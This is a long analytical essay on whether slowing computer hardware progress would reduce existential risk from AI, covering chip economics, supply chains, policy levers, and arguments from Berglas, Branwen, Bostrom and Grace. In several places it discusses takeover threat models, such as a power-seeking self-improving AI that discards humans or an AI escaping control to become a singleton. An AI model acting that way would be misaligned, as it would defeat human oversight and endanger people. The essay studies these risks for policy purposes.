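# Slowing computer hardware progress to reduce existential risk from AI: arguments, evidence and costs

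## Hardware progress and the ways it could be slowed

Slowing computer hardware progress is a proposed way to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. Modern AI systems need an enormous amount of calculation, which they run on specialised chips made by a handful of companies. If the chips improved more slowly, or if factories made fewer of them, AI developers might take longer to build dangerous systems, giving safety researchers and governments more time to prepare. It is not clear that this would work, because developers can also advance by spending more money or finding better methods. Cheap computing also does a lot of good outside AI.

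Proponents of slowing hardware progress usually worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Few people would consider holding back an industry as useful as computer hardware over a smaller danger.

The idea of slowing chip progress predates the current AI boom. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an online essay that relies heavily on data from the early 2010s and before, treats it as a way to influence whether whole brain emulation or AI designed from scratch arrives first. Brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think, would need enormous amounts of hardware, while AI might need far less with efficient algorithms, so slower chips would delay emulation more. The essay discusses how to slow chip progress but not whether anyone should. Justifying the attempt would take a very strong argument, "a case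 I cannot make nor will make here". Contrary to the essay's picture of AI that needs little hardware, AI now trains on tens of thousands of chips at a time, so a hardware slowdown would directly affect it too.

### Chips, compute and Moore's law

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI system, or the capacity to do that calculation. Frontier AI systems get their compute from AI chips, which are processors that do many simple calculations at the same time. Leading examples are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI.

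Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years. People also use the phrase loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing, which is what matters for AI. The usual measure is price-performance, the number of calculations that a dollar of hardware buys. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the 2022 chip did seventeen times as much calculation per dollar. Hardware progress in the strict sense means improving chips in this way, not making more of them.

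Epoch AI credits the gains mainly to denser transistors, better chip designs and lower numerical precision. AI developers found that their models work well with less precise numbers, and halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, leaving little or no room to go further. Future gains will have to come mostly from density and design, so chip factories will probably matter more than they did over the past decade.

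AI gets cheaper through algorithmic progress as well as through better chips. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Chips improve by roughly 50% a year, so most of that fall must have come from elsewhere. Researchers multiply physical compute by the gains from algorithmic progress to get "effective compute". A hardware slowdown directly affects only physical compute.

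### Better chips and bigger budgets

The physical compute that companies buy in a year equals their spending on chips multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Epoch AI publishes quarterly estimates of both. The table below shows total spending for each year in constant 2025 dollars, and the growth in compute, which is the product of the two growth rates.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought |
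|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1× | 1.23× | 3.8× |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6× | 1.91× | 3.1× |

Over the two years, annual purchases of compute rose nearly twelvefold, as spending rose fivefold and performance per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.4. Because these two factors multiply, it is natural to compare their contributions on a logarithmic scale, where higher spending accounts for about two-thirds of the growth and better chips for about a third.

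The shares of growth in computing power that come from higher spending and from better price-performance vary a lot from year to year. Price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then rose steeply as buyers switched to the Blackwell generation of chips, so in 2025 it contributed more than spending did. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The trend since the early 2010s is slower, with a doubling roughly every 2.5 years.

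In a different dataset, better chips account for an even smaller share of the growth in performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months while hardware cost doubled every year. These rates imply that performance per dollar rose by only about 26% a year, and that increased spending produced three-quarters of the growth.

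If chips had stopped improving in 2023 and budgets had grown exactly as they did, purchases of compute would have risen fivefold by 2025 instead of twelvefold. This is not a forecast, because stagnant chips would have changed budgets. A company might have spent less because compute was a worse deal, or more because it needed extra chips to keep up with its rivals. But the calculation suggests that AI compute would have expanded very quickly even if chip improvement had stopped completely.

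That expansion continues, though more slowly than just after ChatGPT's release. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. (The table's higher figure for 2025 uses a different measure of performance and covers a different period.) They see some signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Analysts estimate all such numbers from company accounts and press reports. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, the high end is about twice the low end.

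Raw calculating speed also understates what newer chips can do. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory probably explains part of the gap. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes all the words together, and calculating speed limits how fast it can go. When it writes, it produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the chips have to fetch the model from memory again for each token. In an example from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a model with a trillion parameters requires moving about 500 gigabytes at each step. Faster memory therefore speeds up an agent even when the chip calculates no faster. A policy that slowed improvements in transistors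 but not in memory would let a good deal of hardware progress continue.

AI budgets may be nearing their limit. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June 2026, its *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. Companies can borrow for a while, but they cannot triple spending of $1 trillion a year many times. Once spending growth has to slow, better chips will account for a larger share of the remaining growth in compute, so a hardware slowdown would have a greater effect than it would have had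 in 2024.

### Why so few companies make the chips

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips. They have tens of thousands of employees and take a year or longer to complete a cutting-edge design, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They then send the design files to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin, circular slices of silicon.

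The supply of leading-edge AI chips depends on a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all of the chips, mostly in Taiwan. It relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chip design is a little less concentrated, although Nvidia's chips supplied over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

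Cost explains much of this. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of chipmaking equipment doubles every four years. Actual costs have risen less steadily. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts the cost of a fab at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and cites a 2017 estimate of $20 billion for TSMC's next fab. These figures imply a doubling roughly every five years, before adjusting for inflation. The essay also suggests that a leading fab might cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. That looks too high for this decade at least, because its own figure for a TSMC plant due in 2028 is a little over $32 billion. One fab now costs about as much as the Manhattan Project did, adjusted for inflation.

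Only a company with very large sales can recover an investment of that size, and most manufacturers have dropped out. About 20 could make 130-nanometre chips, which were already old in 2012, but only five could make the 22- and 20-nanometre chips that were new at the time.

*Slowing Moore's Law* argues that pressure on the big fabs would not scatter production among many small ones, because economies of scale are too strong. Small fabs would make chips so expensively that switching to them would itself slow progress. What has happened since mostly supports the essay. When US rules cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain rather than to many small fabs, and its chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025. The realistic way around a restriction seems to be another large, expensive supply chain in a country that rejects the restriction.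 A few governments could therefore exert a great deal of control over chip production, but China would be hard to leave out.

### Four places to intervene

Governments could restrict chip research, chip production, who may own chips, or what owners may use them for. Only restrictions on research slow hardware progress in the strict sense, because the others don't affect how good the best available chip is, at least at first.

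A government could slow research by withdrawing subsidies, taxing the work, or banning particular lines of it, such as the next generation of lithography. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, if all research ended, manufacturers would still find some savings in their existing processes, and then prices would level off. The industry's response to milder measures is hard to predict. Moore's law has held for decades, but this may not mean it is hard to stop, because during that time governments subsidised it, no major war struck Taiwan, Japan or the United States, and nobody seriously tried to slow it worldwide.

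A research freeze would also not remove chips already in service, and it would lengthen their useful lives because no better chips would replace them. Epoch AI found that the median leading AI chip is last used to train a frontier model 3.9 years after its release, because better chips displace it.

Limits on output would cap the number of chips without limiting their quality. The cap could apply to new fabs, EUV machines or memory. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2025, so a cap on it would have taken effect quickly. It would also have hurt the makers of phones, cars and game consoles, who buy from the same memory companies and already faced higher prices that year because of AI. A cap would soon affect the total stock of AI chips, because sales have grown so fast that chips shipped in the last two years make up a large majority of it.

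Output limits could also slow hardware progress indirectly. Manufacturers learn by doing, so their products become cheaper and better as they produce more. Researchers call this pattern the experience curve and have measured it in about sixty areas. A manufacturer that makes fewer chips learns less. Scarcity would also raise prices, so a buyer would get less computation per dollar from the same chip. Measured price-performance would then worsen even though the technology had not, which could make before-and-after comparisons misleading.

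Rules about ownership mostly change where chips go. The main example is export controls, which are government rules on which countries and buyers may obtain chips and chipmaking machines. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, though American companies would have bought a large share anyway. While demand exceeds supply, a chip that one buyer is barred from buying will usually go to another, so the world total changes little. But keeping EUV machines out of China does slow hardware progress there, because it limits how good a chip Chinese fabs can make.

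Limits on use restrict what people can do with the chips they already have. Several governments already impose requirements on AI models whose training compute exceeds a set threshold. A stricter rule could forbid training runs above a certain size while allowing companies to keep running their existing models. This would target dangerous systems more precisely than a research freeze, and hospitals and weather services that only want cheaper computers would be unaffected. But it would also require the most supervision, because inspectors would have to know what is happening inside data centers, and a developer that decided to break the rule would already own everything it needed.

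## The strategic arguments for and against slower hardware

### Berglas's moratorium

Chips are easier to control than software, because almost anyone can write a program but very few companies can make an advanced processor. Anthony Berglas (2008) based one of the earliest proposals to slow hardware on this difference. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, he wanted to outlaw the production of faster chips to "starve any Artificial Intelligence of computing power".

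Berglas feared that a program about as good at programming as people are could write a slightly better version of itself, which could write a better one still, and that this would soon produce an AI far more intelligent than any human. He expected competition to favour whichever AI was best at gaining power, and he couldn't see why such an AI would keep humans around. He regarded designing a friendly AI as wishful thinking, but noted that a chip ban would not stop anyone from trying and would give them more time.

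He doubted that AI software development could be stopped. He roughly calculated that the genetic difference that makes humans more intelligent than chimpanzees might come to only 0.01 megabytes. So a few clever insights might be enough to produce AI, and a small team anywhere could come up with them.

If a few insights are enough, existing computers may be enough too, and a ban on faster ones would come too late. Berglas recognised this problem. He guessed that a machine ten thousand times faster than a desktop would match the brain, and he thought engineers could soon build one from specialised hardware. His ideal was therefore to make new processors weaker and destroy the existing ones. He thought a 10-megahertz machine with 1 megabyte of memory, roughly a 1990 desktop, could still run almost every useful application.

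AI has so far depended on hardware much more than Berglas expected. A 2008 ban on faster hardware would probably have prevented today's leading systems. But algorithmic progress makes his small-team scenario more plausible every year. A chip ban delays AI, and the length of the delay depends on what improved algorithms can do on the old hardware.

Berglas later gave up on the idea. A note in *Slowing Moore's Law* cites Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, who reported from personal communication that he "no longer believes that it is possible to effectively restrict hardware". His doubt about whether a ban could work leaves open whether a working ban would be good.

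Some evidence counts against such pessimism. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. So economic value does not make a technology unstoppable. But hardly any of Grace's examples go into as many other products as chips do, and a chip ban would meet resistance from every industry that uses chips.

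Governments might also be able to slow progress in AI software directly. According to *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, a law against publishing new AI algorithms would stop all but about one person in a thousand, and almost every company. That number is a guess, but the big AI companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so a research ban could stop them without making everyone else's computers worse. Chip limits would then mostly be a backstop against the few who ignored the law.

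### Branwen's chain of claims

Gwern Branwen wrote *Slowing Moore’s Law* in 2012, before coming across Berglas's proposal. The argument runs as follows:

1. Emulating a human brain takes enormous computing power.
2. Computers will become that powerful only if Moore's law continues.
3. Moore's law depends on making cheap processors in large numbers, in ever more advanced fabs.
4. Those fabs are expensive, and governments could shut them down or regulate them, though terrorists could not.
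5. Therefore, worldwide regulation of fabs could delay brain emulation.

Someone who feared emulations could slow hardware to let designed AI arrive first, but people already disagreed about whether that would be a good trade. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), summarises several reasons the philosopher considered for thinking emulations safer. People might understand emulations better than other AI, and emulations would inherit human values. But nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave, and humans are often not very nice. Attempting emulation might also produce crude brain-inspired AI, which Bostrom thought was probably bad. Even if emulations came first, someone could still build designed AI later, and the world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions.

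The first claim in the chain is true but vague, because the estimates Branwen cites range from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>43</sup> calculations per second, depending on whether an emulation can model neurons in groups or has to track individual molecules. Projections at the time had supercomputers reaching the low figure by 2019 and the high one by 2111. Slowing chips now therefore comes too late to delay emulation much if the low figure is right, and emulation was not going to happen this century if the high one is.

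The second claim has turned out to be only partly true. An organisation with enough money can get a very powerful computer without waiting for better chips, as AI companies have largely done.

Branwen's evidence that chipmaking is fragile comes partly from accidents. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that had a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. Drive prices had been halving every year, but after the floods they doubled, which set progress back by about two years. Branwen then predicted future prices by assuming that the old rate of improvement would resume. On that assumption, a dollar would have bought 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought only 33, so progress had not returned to its earlier pace. The floods may not be the only cause, because mergers had also reduced the industry to three manufacturers, which had less reason to cut prices.

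A smaller accident in 2010 cut power to a Toshiba memory plant for 0.07 seconds. One analyst expected it to reduce world shipments of flash memory by 7.5% over about two months, but to have no effect over the whole year. A government that wanted to slow chip progress for a decade would therefore need to apply steady pressure, since the industry can absorb a brief shock.

Branwen also cites simple economic models in which rising fab costs would end Moore's law between 2015 and 2025, even without intervention. But price-performance is still improving quickly.

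Of Branwen's premises, events have most undermined one outside the numbered chain, that designed AI would need little hardware. Regulating fabs today would delay designed AI, which the strategy was meant to favour. People who now want slower chips propose the same method as Branwen, but they want to delay designed AI rather than favour it.

### Bostrom's case against faster hardware

Bostrom concluded in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that faster hardware progress is probably bad for the world on balance, for several reasons that *Superintelligence 27* sets out.

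Faster hardware brings machine intelligence sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. When computing is cheap, developers can also get to powerful AI by brute force, without knowing much about why it works. For example, a program can reach the same strength at the board game Go with a crude algorithm on a fast computer as with a clever algorithm on a slow one. Bostrom thought AI built by brute force would probably be more dangerous.

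The point about understanding has held up well. Berglas had already complained that neural networks learn "unintelligible arrays of numbers", and today's leading models are very large neural networks. Slower chips might not reverse this, though, because developers short of compute would look for more efficient methods, which could be just as hard to understand.

Another worry concerns the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier guide from the same reading group, covers Bostrom's formula for its speed:

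rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If the effort doubles while the resistance halves, improvement goes four times as fast. Plentiful hardware lowers the resistance, because an AI can become more capable just by running on more machines. (Spare capacity of this kind is called hardware overhang.)

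Governments have less chance to respond during a fast takeoff, and cheap hardware makes it harder to limit how much computing power an AI can access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI that can replace human researchers could compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

Bostrom saw one advantage in a fast takeoff, which is that it makes a singleton more likely, meaning a single power that can coordinate the whole world. One project might pull so far ahead that it had no rivals left to race or fight, whereas a slow takeoff could leave several competing powers, which Bostrom considered bad. This is a weak reason to want faster chips, because whether a singleton is good depends on who controls it, and an AI that had escaped human control could also be a singleton.

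Cheap hardware also helps small projects compete, and Bostrom expected small projects to care less about safety. They have had little chance at the frontier, where competing costs billions of dollars a quarter. The argument is stronger for groups that copy existing systems. A small group will eventually be able to afford a system that only a large company can afford today, and slower hardware progress would delay this. It would also keep the most powerful AI under the control of fewer groups, which would make it easier to regulate but also easier to abuse.

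Bostrom weighed these arguments against the wider benefits of computing. Cheap hardware made the internet possible, and the internet helped people who worry about AI risk find one another. But he thought existing hardware was good enough for many of the tools that help people communicate and deliberate.

In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei doubted that anyone can tell when there is enough computing power. People in the 1800s probably thought they had plenty of machines, and people in the 1960s probably thought they had plenty of computation. Berglas made a similar mistake about his 1990 desktop, which could not run any of today's leading AI systems. Amodei's objection is a good answer to anyone who is sure that computing has nothing important left to offer. It weakens Bostrom's conclusion less, because a slowdown would only delay the benefits of computing. For existential risk, those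 benefits count against a slowdown only if they make a catastrophe less likely, and nobody in this debate has named a major safeguard that requires better chips.

Bostrom's conclusion also depends on whose interests count. He reached it from what he calls the impersonal perspective, in which it matters that future generations get to exist. Extinction would eliminate an enormous future, while a ten-year delay would sacrifice very little of it. The person-affecting perspective gives weight mainly to people who are already alive. Most of them will die within a century, and advanced technology might save some of them, so speed looks more attractive. But people with a decent chance of a very long life also have more to lose in a catastrophe, so according to the reading group's guide, they should become cautious again once they have that chance.

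### Differential technological development

Slowing AI progress does not necessarily make AI safer. Bostrom's general principle of differential technological development is to hold back technologies that raise existential risk and speed up those that lower it, so that the protective ones arrive first. For AI, this means solving what he calls the control problem (how to make sure that a superintelligent system has good effects on humanity) before anyone builds such a system.

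Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends III*, argued that the speed of AI progress matters less than its speed relative to work on the control problem. He was defending his own research, which aimed to create general AI. He hoped that by taking part in the field he would raise the share of AI researchers who care about control, and he thought this would probably outweigh the harm of slightly speeding up AI.

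Whether slower chips reduce the risk depends partly on how much they slow safety research relative to dangerous AI. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI is ten years away, safety researchers need twelve years, and slower chips stretch the ten years to thirteen. If safety research keeps its old pace, it finishes a year before dangerous AI arrives. But if safety researchers need the same chips and slow down in the same proportion, they take 15.6 years, and the shortfall grows from two years to 2.6.

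Actual safety research falls somewhere between these cases. Mathematical and policy work need few chips, but experiments on the most advanced models need many, and they also need those models to exist. A general slowdown in chip improvement is therefore a blunt way to develop the safe technology first.

Limits on the use of hardware can be more selective than slowing its progress, because they can exempt safety experiments. Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), for example, proposes hard limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks, so that researchers could work on AI that humans can understand and control. Grace suggests moving money and people from building larger models to understanding them, which would change the ratio between the two without restricting chips.

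### The risks of waiting

Delay has its own dangers. Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risks, which the world takes once, when it makes a transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, since every year adds another chance of it. Building superintelligence is mainly a step risk. People can use a delay to make that transition safer, but delay does not automatically reduce the risk.

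One calculation can combine the two kinds of risk. Let *h* be the yearly probability of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and *d* the length of the delay in years. Let *p* be the probability that the AI transition causes such a catastrophe if it happens now, and *q* the probability if it happens after the delay. Humanity's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe is 1 − *p* without the delay and (1 − *h*)<sup>*d*</sup> × (1 − *q*) with it.

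Suppose that the AI transition now carries a 10% risk and that the delay lasts five years. If the other dangers amount to 0.1% a year, the delay is worthwhile as long as it brings the AI risk below about 9.5%. If they amount to 1% a year, the delay has to nearly halve the AI risk, to below 5.4%. A longer delay has to reduce the AI risk by more. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That could mean living with the other dangers for up to fourteen more years.

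The calculation assumes that a successful AI transition would end all the other dangers, an assumption that favors moving faster. Some people believe something close to this. One objection Grace collected is that advanced AI would help so much with other existential risks that building it would lower the total risk.

The calculation also treats the yearly danger as constant, though it may be rising. BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023) recounts a "modified Moore's law" from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk: the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The joke's serious point is that dangerous abilities get easier to acquire as technology improves. To the extent that cheap computing causes this, slower chips would reduce the danger of waiting as well as the danger from AI. A pause on AI alone would not have that advantage.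 But cheap computing also helps people develop medicines and defences, so slowing it could raise or lower the other risks overall.

Amodei's most ambitious objection was that Bostrom had underestimated the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars, and nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation around any of them. So at least one step between an ordinary star and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely hard to pass. This step is called the Great Filter. It may be in the past, perhaps because life almost never begins, in which case humanity has already been lucky. But if it is still ahead, humanity will probably fail there as everyone else did.

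Amodei gave a reason to think the hard step lies ahead. Far more civilisations reach humanity's present stage if the early steps are easy than if they are nearly impossible. On one theory of how people should reason from their own existence, the fact that we are at this stage is therefore evidence that the early steps were easy and the hard one is still to come.

The Great Filter is probably not the kind of AI that Bostrom feared, because an AI that killed its creators and then colonised the universe would be as visible as its creators would have been if they had colonised it themselves. Other dangers are more likely candidates, especially those that would strike before AI arrives. If Amodei is right, the risk of waiting is high, and a slowdown would expose humanity to it for longer.

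Readers of the guide found gaps in this argument. An AI could destroy a civilisation and never leave its planet, so the lack of visible life in space does not rule out AI as the filter. One reader doubted that the known dangers combined are deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation, and took this as a sign that the filter is in the past. Another thought the hard step was the appearance of cellular life.

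Even if the filter lies ahead, it is a poor argument for hurrying. It must have stopped practically every civilisation that reached this stage, presumably including some that built AI as fast as they could. If building AI quickly had saved them, astronomers should be able to see the results. Amodei's argument is a reason to worry more about unknown dangers, but it doesn't show how to escape them. It deserves much less weight than direct estimates of the risk from war or engineered diseases.

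### Whether anyone would use the extra time

A delay does little good if nobody prepares during it. Grace lists several versions of this doubt. One is that a delay might only postpone people's deaths by a few years. Another is that safety research may be most productive just before dangerous AI exists, when researchers have something similar to study. In that case it might be best to get as close to dangerous AI as possible and then stop.

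Grace suspects that people are too quick to treat temporary delays as worthless. A few extra years could matter in a field as young as AI safety. But a freeze on chip research would affect AI only gradually, because new chips and fabs take so long to design and build. Nobody could time its effects to arrive just as AI became dangerous. A government that wanted to stop AI progress at the last moment would need limits on chip use, which can apply to chips that are already running.

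One advantage of slower chips is that they could lengthen the final stage of AI development, along with all the others, giving researchers more time to study each generation of models before the next one replaced it.

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that the need for preparation is a reason to start dangerous research sooner. Häggström reproduces the argument from Bostrom's book, where it applies to any risky technology. Drexler reasoned that reducing the risks takes a long period of serious preparation, which society will not begin until a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier will take longer to succeed because the technologies it depends on are still weak, so society will have more time to prepare.

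Bostrom presented this as an example of how political second-guessing can turn a reason for stopping into a reason for going ahead. Whatever its merits in 2014, the argument now favors slower hardware. The large research effort already exists, so it can no longer be started earlier, and several governments have begun to regulate the biggest models. Drexler's point that weak supporting technology leaves more time for preparation still applies, and chips are AI's most important supporting technology.

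### When slower hardware lowers the risk

Slower hardware lowers existential risk if it delays dangerous AI more than it delays safety work, and if preparation during the delay removes more risk than the world faces while waiting. Both conditions are easier to meet when AI developers depend heavily on new chips. If existing chips are enough to build dangerous AI, as Berglas feared, freezing chip research achieves little. It could also do harm by pushing researchers towards more efficient methods, because a method cannot be withdrawn once it spreads, and it would make every existing chip more dangerous. Limiting how people use chips would still work in that case, but limiting how many are made would help only if developers needed many more of them.

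It also matters who slows down. Grace reports the worry, raised by the blogger Scott Alexander, that trying to slow AI would mostly affect the United States and its more careful companies, so more reckless developers would reach advanced AI first. A worldwide slowdown in chip improvement avoids much of this problem because the best available chips improve more slowly for everyone. A slowdown limited to one country or to volunteering companies could easily raise the risk.

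If governments held back chip improvements for a decade and then released them all at once, they might bring about the fast takeoff that Bostrom wanted to avoid. A slowdown would also be dangerous when war between major powers was likely, especially if the restrictions themselves made war more likely.

Bostrom's conclusion that slower hardware would reduce existential risk still looks right for a lasting, worldwide slowdown. The main arguments against it hold only if waiting is very dangerous or if safety research slows almost as much as AI does, and neither seems likely for a moderate delay. The case is much weaker for partial or brief slowdowns, which governments would find easiest to arrange.

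## Whether a slowdown would store up a sudden jump

A temporary slowdown could be dangerous when it ends. If several years' worth of progress then arrives within a few months, researchers and governments get less time with each new level of AI than they would have had without the slowdown. Opponents of an AI pause often make this argument, usually under the name "hardware overhang", and mostly against bans on AI training. The argument applies quite differently to limits on chips, and in some ways it supports them.

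### How spare chips pile up

The argument has five steps:

1. Governments ban the training of more capable AI for several years.
2. Chipmakers keep improving their chips during the ban.
3. The ban ends.
4. Developers can immediately train on far more compute than anyone used before.
5. AI capability leaps towards the level it would have reached without the ban.

Nobody would have studied the models in between, because they would never have existed. Someone who accepts all five steps might prefer steady progress, even though it would bring dangerous AI sooner.

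The size of the jump depends on how much hardware accumulates. Suppose price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, between its recent pace and its longer trend. After three years, a dollar buys about 2.7 times as much computation (1.4<sup>3</sup>). This assumes that AI budgets stay the same and that chip designers keep up their pace while their biggest customers cannot train new models.

A 2.7-fold jump is small next to the nearly twelvefold rise in yearly compute purchases from 2023 to 2025. A very large jump would require a long ban, or companies would have to keep buying more chips as well as better ones. If the computing power of the chips sold each quarter kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 16 times as high after three years. Companies would buy that many chips only if running their existing models brought in enough money to pay for them.

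Spare chips can also undermine a ban before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other, while compute doubles every six months. The country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months after two years, because it would have more chips to cheat with. The other country would have less and less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. These numbers describe an invented scenario, but the mechanism is plausible, and a limit on chips would weaken it.

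Developers could use spare chips for safety research instead of a sudden jump. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that pauses for a year while its compute quadruples. Following its original development path a year late would then take an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. But its rivals would have the same spare chips, so someone would probably have to enforce this restraint after the pause.

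### What piles up when the chips stop improving

Step 2 of the argument fails for a hardware slowdown, because better chips don't accumulate. Researchers can still find better methods, though. Improvements in method that go unused while hardware is restricted are called algorithmic overhang.

Methods could accumulate much faster than chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a rate of about threefold a year, meaning that each year developers need about a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. The table compounds this rate and the 1.4-fold rate for chips.

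| What keeps improving | Growth per year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (on a fixed budget) | 1.4× | 2.7× | 5.4× |
| Methods | 3× | 27× | 243× |
| Both | 4.2× | 74× | about 1,300× |

A ban on large training runs stores up the largest potential jump, because chips and AI methods can both keep improving while nobody is allowed to combine them in a bigger model. A freeze on chip research stores up less, because only the methods can keep improving.

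Most of the 243-fold gain would arrive gradually during a chip freeze, rather than all at once when the freeze ended. Developers adopt better methods when they find them, and would run them on the old chips. A method goes unused only if nobody has enough hardware to benefit from it, or if the law also forbids using it.

The figure does mean that a limit on chips gets weaker with time. If a system takes 100,000 chips to train today, then five years from now developers could train an equally capable one in the same time with about 400. A small group could hide 400 chips much more easily than 100,000.

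Both readings assume that methods keep improving threefold a year even without new chips for experiments, and that the improvements work as well on small systems as on large ones. If a shortage of chips meant that each threefold improvement took two years, methods would improve about 16-fold in five years instead of 243-fold.

### Whether methods improve without new chips

Many important methods needed very little hardware to invent. Barnett listed 36 improvements behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half would have been possible with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used one machine that was less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

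A worldwide chip freeze would leave developers with millions of chips, so on this evidence it would not stop research into methods. But Barnett counted only the experiments that inventors reported in their papers, which leaves out failed attempts and most later tests on bigger models. Experiments are also using more computing power. If the trend continues, developing a typical improvement in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s.

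Counting improvements also gives a minor tweak the same weight as the transformer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much compute the transformer saves compared with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. They estimated that an early version of the transformer would be 352 times as efficient at the amounts of compute used in 2023, but this is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. They concluded that limits on compute might slow progress in methods substantially.

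These two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. Researchers needed only a tiny machine to invent the transformer, but they needed a larger one to get most of its benefit. If researchers found a similar technique under a chip limit, much of its value would be unavailable until they got more hardware. This is the clearest way a chip limit could store up a sudden jump.

Researchers might also miss such a method because it would look unimpressive on the hardware they had. When *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several known improvements on a small model, the ones that depend on large amounts of compute did nothing or made it slightly worse. Other improvements helped at every scale, and the paper predicts that researchers would concentrate on those if hardware stopped improving. Developers could use these improvements immediately, so the gains would add to AI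 progress during a freeze but not to the jump at the end.

The amount of research may not stay constant either, because AI systems that can do AI research could supply a great deal of extra labour without any new chips. Whether this would speed up progress depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. A value above 1 means that extra labour can largely make up for scarce compute, and a value of 0 means that it cannot do so at all.

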